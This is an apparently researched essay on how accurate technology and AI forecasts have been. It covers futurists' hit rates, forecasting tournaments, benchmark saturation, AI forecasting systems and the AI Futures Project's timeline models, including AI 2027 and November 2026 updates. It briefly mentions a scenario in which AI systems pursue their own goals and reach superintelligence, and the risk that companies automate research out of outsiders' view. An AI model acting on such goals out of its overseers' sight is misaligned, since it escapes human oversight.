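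Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined forecasts of AI itself in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 published predictions they worked from, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Most of those dates had not arrived, so they couldn't simply count successes and instead looked for patterns that would suggest the forecasters knew something. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years ahead, whatever year they were made in. A date in that range is close enough to be exciting, but the forecaster won't have to answer for it soon. The data didn't support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

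The paper became famous for another claim, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. In 2016, four years after the paper appeared, Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the result comparing experts with non-experts came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering at 15 to 25 years is a separate result. It is a reason to distrust the predicted dates but doesn't show that they are wrong, since a prediction made in 2010 could fit the pattern and still come true.

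### Are famous futurists' records poor or acceptable?

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics answered that past thinkers had been hopeless at this sort of prediction. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to check the record of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions.

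*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes how Arb's researchers searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, for predictions that involved technology. They marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base it on). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed the author's average time span. The table shows the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, and its last column counts ambiguous ones as misses.

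| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out ambiguous | Correct, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov was right on 10 of his 21 predictions rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Clarke on 14 of 24, and Heinlein on 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky called Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and the overall record "fine".

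He admitted that there was no benchmark for "fine" and that other people might judge the same predictions differently. For example, Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "much sooner" than in fifty years. Arb marked this as incorrect, but a reader of Karnofsky's post cited the score as open to dispute. A man orbited the Earth twelve years after Heinlein wrote, so he was right if space travel means that somebody goes to space, but wrong if it means that ordinary people can buy a ticket.

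The programmer Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion a few months later. In the link post *Dan Luu*, Linch (2022) summarises his argument that futurists have quite a bad record and that this counts against present efforts to predict the distant future. Luu started from a list of well-known futurists on Wikipedia and judged their predictions strictly as written. The most accurate futurist he could score was right 10 percent of the time, and Kurzweil was right 7 percent of the time. He found better records among some people in the software industry who understood their subject in detail and examined their own mistakes, but he had chosen them because he remembered them as accurate.

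Kurzweil's case shows how much the scoring rule can matter. He gave himself a score of 86 percent. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong rated the predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil had published in 1999, and judged about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. They rated 52 percent of his predictions for 2019 as plainly false, and the false and weakly false ones outnumbered the true and weakly true ones by nearly three to one. These percentages come from different lists, but even a single set of ratings can produce different scores. When only the more thorough assessors are counted, "true" was the most common rating for 14 of the 105 predictions for 2019, but only 3 had an average rating closer to "true" than to "weakly true".

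Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they studied different people and because Luu judged predictions more strictly by their exact wording. They also ask different questions. Karnofsky asks whether people can make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. He notes that hit rates of 40 to 50 percent keep turning up, and that the forecasters often looked foolish only because they had sounded so certain. He deliberately did not ask Arb to assess how confident the three writers had been.

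This distinction makes Kahn and Wiener look better than they do in Muehlhauser's account. Being right about 45 of a hundred inventions is impressive if an informed person in 1967 would have expected 20, but poor if he would have expected 70. Without that number, nobody can say whether a futurist's hit rate is good. The evidence of overconfidence is firmer, because measuring it takes only the forecaster's own probabilities and the results. Overconfidence may also be the worse fault for planners, who can use a source that is right half the time if they know how often it is right.

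Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, but language models may make such checking faster. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried giving them part of the work. OpenAI's o1 extracted 15 predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14. Ten predictions appeared in both sets, and seven of those received the same score. Spicer thinks a Brier score would be inappropriate for such texts because authors like Asimov gave no probabilities. Software can help find and score predictions, but it can't recover how sure the author was.

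### Who keeps score?

Some forecasters now write their predictions so that others can score them. They give a probability instead of saying something will or may happen. Before anyone answers, the organisers write a resolution rule, which fixes the deadline, the source that will settle the question and what counts as a yes. Afterwards they publish the scores, including the bad ones.

IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran the largest early test of these habits, a tournament that lasted from 2011 to 2015. Teams forecast several hundred political and economic events, and the organisers used Brier scores to compare the teams. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Less than an hour of training in probability made people measurably more accurate, and the top 2 percent, whom the project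 called "superforecasters", mostly stayed good in later years. So practice and feedback can reduce the errors that Tetlock had found earlier. But most of the questions had answers within a year, so the tournament doesn't show that the same people could forecast technology decades ahead.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site that opened in 2015, applies similar rules to longer-range questions, many of them about technology. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, scored the first questions to come due from a tournament it had held three years earlier. It reported that both superforecasters and subject experts had underestimated progress in AI. Sackman had been unable to find this kind of result in 1974. The forecasters learned of their mistake after three years, compared with thirty-five years for *The Year 2000*.

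Some evidence suggests that the field has become more aware of its errors. A government agency paid for the IARPA tournament. Surveys of AI researchers now usually ask for probabilities, which the 1972 survey did not. Karnofsky reports that he and the people who wrote Open Philanthropy's forecasts of AI had generally trained in calibration. He suspects that earlier norms discouraged forecasters from admitting how unsure they were.

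Forecasters of the 1960s knew that they could be wrong. Gordon and Helmer claimed no reliability for their dates, and Kahn and Wiener denied that they were predicting at all. But they had no measurement of how often they were wrong. A general warning at the front of a book is no substitute, because it applies equally to the forecasts of satellite broadcasts and of hibernation. Most forecasters still don't seem to know their own error rates. Karnofsky searched widely for systematic studies of futurists' records and found few, and the best-known futurist of the period graded his own predictions.

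The people who score forecasts chose to, so their habits are weak evidence about everyone else's. They are also a fairly small circle. Muehlhauser worked at the foundation that Karnofsky helped to run, Karnofsky commissioned Arb, and Armstrong studied the AI predictions and organised the assessments of Kurzweil. Most companies that announce when a technology will arrive still don't publish a probability beforehand or a score afterwards.

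## Has forecasting technology become harder?

Forecasters who publish their scores also publish their mistakes, so a field that starts keeping score can seem to be getting worse when it is only becoming more honest. Whether the task itself has become harder depends on what "harder" means. People use the word in at least four ways:

- Forecasts a fixed number of years ahead have larger errors.
- Forecasts have larger errors for a fixed amount of change, such as a hundredfold improvement.
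- Experts disagree more.
- Forecasters have poorer means of measuring progress.

### How speed affects errors

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether some measure of AI doubles every four months or every seven. Over three years, the shorter doubling time gives nine doublings, or 512-fold growth. The longer one gives just over five, or about 35-fold growth. The two forecasts differ by a factor of about 14.

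For a technology that improves at a sixth of the speed, the doubling time would be either 24 or 42 months. The forecaster's uncertainty is proportionally the same, but after three years the two forecasts differ by a factor of only about 1.6.

| Doubling time | Growth in three years | Time to grow 512-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 512-fold | 3 years |
| 7 months | 35-fold | 5¼ years |
| 24 months | 2.8-fold | 18 years |
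| 42 months | 1.8-fold | 31½ years |

If progress in a field speeds up, errors three years ahead should grow even if forecasters are as skilful as before, but errors for a given amount of change should stay the same. Someone forecasting the slow technology 18 years ahead also has to choose between 512-fold and 35-fold growth. Dates even become easier to forecast. The date of 512-fold growth is uncertain by a little over two years for the fast technology and by more than thirteen for the slow one.

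This makes forecasting harder only in fields that have sped up. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist Kay argued around 1999 that most fields had not. Productivity in the United States had risen more slowly in the 25 years or so after 1970 than in the 25 years before. Kay found Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts surprisingly good on electronics and mostly wrong elsewhere. Travellers usually crossed the Atlantic by liner in 1939 and could do it in six hours by jet in 1969, but over the next thirty years the main improvement was more comfortable seats. Outside electronics, forecasters of that period went wrong because change slowed down, and anyone who had extended the 1960s trends in transport, materials or drugs would have expected far more than happened.

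### AI forecasts since 2022

AI progress has sped up, and forecasters have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by 2025. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities they assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

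| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. But they were not independent. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts replied that AI capabilities rise together, so forecasters may have made one big mistake between 2022 and 2026 rather than many separate ones. If the four results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would be 2.3 percent, the smallest figure in the column. That is still a low chance, but good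 forecasters should expect a few events this unlikely to happen.

The same tournament gives a reason not to treat AI as a special case, because forecasters expected too much of climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. Two years earlier, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times too high. The industry had barely grown. Across all the scored questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even a rule that predicted no change. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued.

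The institute now also runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected the best AI system to score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems, of which earlier models had together solved three and GPT-5.2 solved five.

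Progress almost reached another of the panel's year-end forecasts within three weeks. On 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon that METR had measured at an 80 percent success rate was about 1.5 hours. In a survey that opened that day, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

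Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and not by much. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but he found that his own forecasts had also been too low.

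One group did better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. An organisation called the AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median forecasts:

| Measure | At the time | Forecast | Result |
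|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
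| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, and o3 raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent, so many respondents may have had a much smaller increase left to predict. Still, the respondents forecast large changes in test scores fairly well a year ahead. Their revenue forecasts were far less accurate, even though they expected faster progress than almost anyone else.

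The revenue error is ordinary for the amount of change, though it looks huge. Starting from the figure in the survey, revenue doubled about 2.7 times, and the forecast allowed for about 1.8 doublings, or two thirds as many. In 1964, when the world had about 3.3 billion people, RAND's population panel forecast 5.1 billion for 2000. The actual figure was 6.2 billion, so the panel also foresaw about two thirds of the growth, measured in doublings, but over 36 years instead of one. Two examples can't establish a rule, but they fit the arithmetic. AI forecasters now make errors within a year or two that once took decades to build up, and it isn't clear that their errors are larger for the same amount of change.

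### Shifting dates and disagreement

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others, chosen at random, when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the year by which the researchers' combined forecasts put the chance at 50 percent.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
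|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast date for machines that can do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the wording of the question affected the forecasts far more than developments in AI did. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. AI Impacts also found that researchers gave earlier dates when asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent than when asked for the chance by a given year.

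In early 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in the 2050s. By early 2025 the forecast had moved earlier, to about 2031, and over the following year it moved later again, to about 2033.

Forecasters ought to change their minds when they learn something, so such changes don't in themselves mean that forecasting has become harder. Changes that all go the same way are more worrying, because a forecaster who expects to bring his date forward next year should bring it forward now. A panel that is repeatedly surprised by fast progress is therefore probably adjusting too slowly. Reversals like the one on Metaculus are a fairly healthy sign.

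Experts disagree about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts. On the hard programming problems, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent by 2030, while the median expert expected 33 percent. Better data might not settle such disputes. METR (2025) reports that experts draw very different conclusions from measurements of how well AI systems do AI research. Some expect an economic transformation, while others doubt there will be any dramatic effect.

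Experts may disagree no more than they used to. Estimates in the 1972 survey of computer scientists ranged from under 20 years to over 50. RAND's panels ended closer together, but the Delphi method had pushed them toward agreement. Assuming most of its panel will agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists, the institute's median expert now gives a 25 percent chance that they will agree by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. This 26-year range reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty, which the 1972 survey did not record. Nobody seems to have asked comparable groups the same question over enough decades to show a trend in disagreement.

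Some apparent disagreement also comes from confusing questions. One of the panel's questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked members what share of the panel would later choose each as closest to reality. The institute reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that the share of the panel expected to choose a scenario is different from the scenario's probability. A member who thinks 30 percent of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer "30 percent" whether they are 51 or 99 percent sure of that. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, adds that many respondents probably misread the question because it was long and complicated. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main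 findings were unaffected.

### Tests that wear out

Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025. The best AI system at the time solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the set, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer tell strong systems apart. A test on which systems had barely begun to score was useless for measuring the best of them fourteen months later. (The corrections mean that the two scores don't come from exactly the same test.)

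Suppose a forecaster predicted in July 2025 that the best Tier 4 score in July 2028 would be 95 percent. The actual score will be close to 100 percent whether AI progress triples in speed or stops tomorrow. Her forecast will look very accurate even if she badly underestimated AI, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent. METR has a similar problem measuring time horizons above 16 hours.

Forecasters also have less history to extend when tests are short-lived. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, expected forecast errors are larger when the trend is estimated from fewer past yearly changes. For a forecast three years ahead, the expected error with two past changes is nearly 1.5 times as large, on a logarithmic scale, as with twenty.

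Faults in a benchmark can make correct forecasts look wrong. The 421 forecasters expected a top score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and the best score was 80.9. Epoch doubted that flawed problems explained the gap, since other analyses suggested that only 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark was faulty. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which models had often failed. At least 59.4 percent of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a system that solved every problem correctly might have scored no more than about 84 percent.

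Many of the questions forecasters asked in the 1960s were too vague for anyone to check the answers precisely. An AI forecaster today can name a test, a score and a deadline. Measurement has become more exact, but each AI test stays useful for a much shorter time than earlier measures did.

### Hit rates over a century

Wise's study of 1890 to 1940 and Albright's of 1967 to 2000 both found that under half of forecasts were correct, so they show no clear decline in accuracy. If forecasting technology had become much harder in general, accuracy should have fallen.

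The similar hit rates are weak evidence that forecasting did not become harder, because the two sets of forecasts differ in almost every respect. Wise included predictions about social effects and counted those that came true late, while Kahn and Wiener chose innovations that they considered very likely and gave them a deadline. The hit rate could also have stayed constant while forecasting became harder if forecasters made safer predictions.

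The mix of subjects also affects the hit rate. Suppose forecasters always get 80 percent of their computing forecasts right and 40 percent of the others, roughly as Kahn and Wiener did. Their overall hit rate would rise from 48 to 64 percent if computing's share of the list grew from one fifth to three fifths, even though they were no better at forecasting. A fair comparison between periods would need forecasts of similar difficulty, in the same fields and over the same number of years. The two studies also don't cover the years in which AI progress sped up.

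### AI systems as forecasters

People who forecast AI now compete with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that, not long ago, the statistician Nate Silver predicted AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two years. Cowen's prediction seems to have been much closer.

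The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems and people on the same questions. Some questions are about how published statistics and prices will change, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

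Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute was comparing new machines with a statistical projection of old human results. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself lists the same weakness and planned a new human round for the autumn.

Dominus (2026) raises another difficulty in *The Copier Line*. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on its market questions, and that price is already a good forecast. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price. Once Dominus allowed for luck among so many entrants, none had beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Parity between those two on these questions may therefore mean only that both stayed near the market price.

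In the spring of 2026, Metaculus made a more direct comparison by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, well within the margin of error, compared with about 20 a year earlier. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth.

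However, rankings in open competitions can overstate how well bots forecast, because many human entrants answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the example of a bot that came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup, but also 33rd out of the 54 who had answered most of the questions.

AI has at least made short-range forecasting much cheaper. A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI system produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with an AI forecasting company and used to doubt such systems, says their main advantage is stamina. The systems can research the historical frequency of almost every kind of event that bears on a question, where a person would have to rely on judgement.

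Historical frequencies may be of little help in forecasting a technology that is breaking with its past. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters usually do best by starting from these frequencies and adjusting them slightly, but in AI they might have done better with a big idea, such as the belief that larger models would keep improving. The best AI systems and the best human forecasters have both underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, both gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would that year solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In September, OpenAI claimed a result on one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

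Long-range forecasts by AI are also untested. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from the outcomes of its own forecasts and led a public ranking for three weeks in a row. It can learn quickly because its questions resolve within a day or a week. A system that forecast technology ten years ahead would have to wait ten years to learn from its first forecast. One alternative would be to build an AI system with no knowledge of recent decades and ask it to forecast them, but it is hard to make sure that no later information has leaked in.

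### Secrecy and forecasts that change the outcome

Outsiders see an AI system when a company releases it, which may be months after the company's own researchers began to use it. This delay matters more when progress is fast. A forecaster whose information is three months old starts with too low an estimate of current capability. If capability doubles every 24 months, the true level is about 9 percent higher than that estimate, and if it doubles every four months, the true level is about 68 percent higher.

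Old data explain only a small part of the error in the revenue forecast. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the companies' combined rate was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold. Threefold growth from the later figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is closer than the forecast of $16 billion but still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

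Secrecy could do more damage to forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems for their own research first, so they could automate much of it before anyone outside noticed. Current reporting laws either do not cover this use adequately or do not specify what companies must measure, and the figures companies publish voluntarily are incomplete.

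It is hard to say whether secrecy is worse than before. American spy satellites began returning photographs in 1960, and the government kept the programme secret until 1995. But many of RAND's forecasters worked on military projects and had access to secrets of this kind, while most people who forecast AI on public sites have no access to AI companies' secrets.

Forecasts can also change what they predict, as Gordon and Helmer recognised in 1964. This does not always make forecasting harder. From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps based on Moore's law, and companies planned their research to keep up with them, which probably helped the trend last. An alarming forecast can have the opposite effect if it leads a government to restrict a technology. Nobody seems to have measured how strong either effect is in AI, or whether it has grown since the 1960s.

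Forecasters have to guess how companies will react to a result, and a wrong guess seems to have caused part of the error on Cybench, the cybersecurity test. Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts thought companies would be reluctant to report a high score, because it would suggest a dangerous ability to attack computers and bring unwelcome scrutiny. They expected 62 percent, and the best reported score was 82 percent.

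## How do forecasters now allow for a break in the trend?

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development have to estimate when the trend's slope will change and by how much, rather than just extend the line. Some now simulate the research process many times and count how often each date comes up. Others ask how uncertain the date of an intelligence explosion would be even if everyone agreed on the equation that describes it.

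The best-known simulation is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo runs, released in April 2025. It is a story in which AI systems automate programming and reach superintelligence during 2027, and it is distinct from the numerical forecasts released with it. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the AI systems have in the story. Any detail that specific is unlikely, so the story describes one path among many.

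### From one line to many simulated futures

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out a method that goes roughly like this:

1. Extend the trend in METR's time horizons, and guess which horizon an "automated coder" would need. This is an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.
2. Convert that horizon into an amount of effective computing (chips and better algorithms combined). The date now depends on how fast chips, staff and algorithms improve.
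3. Let AI systems do more of the programming as they get better, which speeds up research. Let the growth of chips and staff slow down if money or electricity runs short.
4. After the automated coder arrives, follow the AI systems' "research taste", their skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. When it matches that of the best human researcher, the result is a "superhuman AI researcher", and the company no longer needs human researchers.
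5. Let the AI systems improve themselves. If their taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. If not, the explosion fizzles out until the company gets more chips.

In a single run of the model, each uncertain quantity has one value, so the run gives one date. The modellers then run the model many more times, each time drawing new values from the ranges they find plausible. This procedure is called Monte Carlo simulation. As a hypothetical example, if an automated coder arrived by the end of 2028 in 300 of 1,000 runs, the model would give that outcome a 30 percent chance.

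The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

The time horizon is an awkward starting point because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

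An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u today, uplift minus 1 doubles every d months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait in months is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses are u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20. With these values, it takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. In the table, U stays at 20 while u and d vary.

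| Source of today's uplift | Uplift | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' own estimates | 4 | 3.6 months | June 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's central guess | 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| Top of the range in a METR study | 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| Bottom of that range | 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |

Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part in the study. These biases alone could make forecasts differ by almost three years, even if forecasters agree on the shape of the curve. The full model also includes the speed-up from automation, which progressively shortens the doubling time.

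Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he guessed the main values for all three methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had chosen the inputs. He and his colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed what they already believed.

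### How the dates moved

The table shows the authors' own medians after their adjustments. The 2025 "superhuman coder" milestone was slightly more demanding than the automated coder.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount | – |
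| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The original model had given medians of 2027 to 2028 for the superhuman coder. In December 2025 a new version put the full automation of programming three to five years later. Little had happened in the world to justify the change, which came mostly from a new way of modelling research automation. The group now expected that, until programming was fully automated, AI would speed up research less than it had previously thought. In the first months of 2026 the dates began to move earlier again, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

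The medians leave out most of the uncertainty. In August Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2027 and a 90 percent chance that it would arrive by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070. Their 90 percent dates are forty years apart, even though they share a model and have read the same evidence.

### Grading the scenario

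*AI 2027* gave many figures for specific dates, so Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, could check them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they gave a measure a score of 1 if it was moving at the scenario's pace and 0.5 if it was moving at half that pace. The overall score, averaged over categories, was about 0.65. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 0.75, and taking their median 0.84. At a pace of 0.65, the scenario's rapid advance from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

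By August, using newer data, AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. It also listed predictions that had missed. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this. The worst numerical error was in predicting how much the public would worry about AI.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that an average of 65 percent hid the most important number. By the forecasters' own estimate, uplift was only 17 percent of what they had predicted, and test scores and data-centre construction had helped considerably to raise the average. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, which had stood at 80 percent of the prediction, had since overtaken it. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because revenue is decent evidence that customers find AI useful, but AI can be useful to them without speeding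 up AI research. The group later gave a better answer, which was that it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began, so part of the shortfall was there from the start.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam disputes METR's time horizons. METR's tasks have results that a program can check, while real research is messier. He argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems managing much shorter tasks at work than the charts imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded alone at 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. METR had estimated a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours or more for a model from the previous spring.

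This is a strong objection to reading METR's horizon as the length of job that an AI system can do in an office, but a weaker argument that progress is slow. In March the same agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 percent of tasks twice as long. The task length at which they succeeded 23 percent of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds slower growth in the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time, a success rate that matters more to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

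### November 2026

On 5 November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

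Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, its factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Their previous forecasts were less than three months old, and even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November. METR's estimate also contradicted the assumption behind the group's largest revision, in December 2025, when it moved its forecast dates later because it expected slower research before full automation.

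Forecasters updated the model by keeping its assumptions and discarding every simulated run in which the speed-up in November 2026 did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because this meant the speed-up had been growing more slowly than in most of the remaining runs. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

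All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI systems will outperform top human experts at nearly every mental task before 2028.

Discarding runs that don't fit an observation is a sensible way to learn from it, but fewer than 40 of every 1,000 runs with Kokotajlo's August settings would have had such a large speed-up. The new dates therefore come from combinations of values that the group had thought improbable, and if the model's structure is wrong, some of those runs may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. The group suspects that some of the model's parameters or equations are wrong and calls its search for the fault highly preliminary. It also said that it had published in a hurry.

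In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings before having second thoughts. He points out that they concern only AI research. A system could be superhuman at AI research and still lack the data to master law or biology. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often expect progress to stall between AI research and other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence for or against this.

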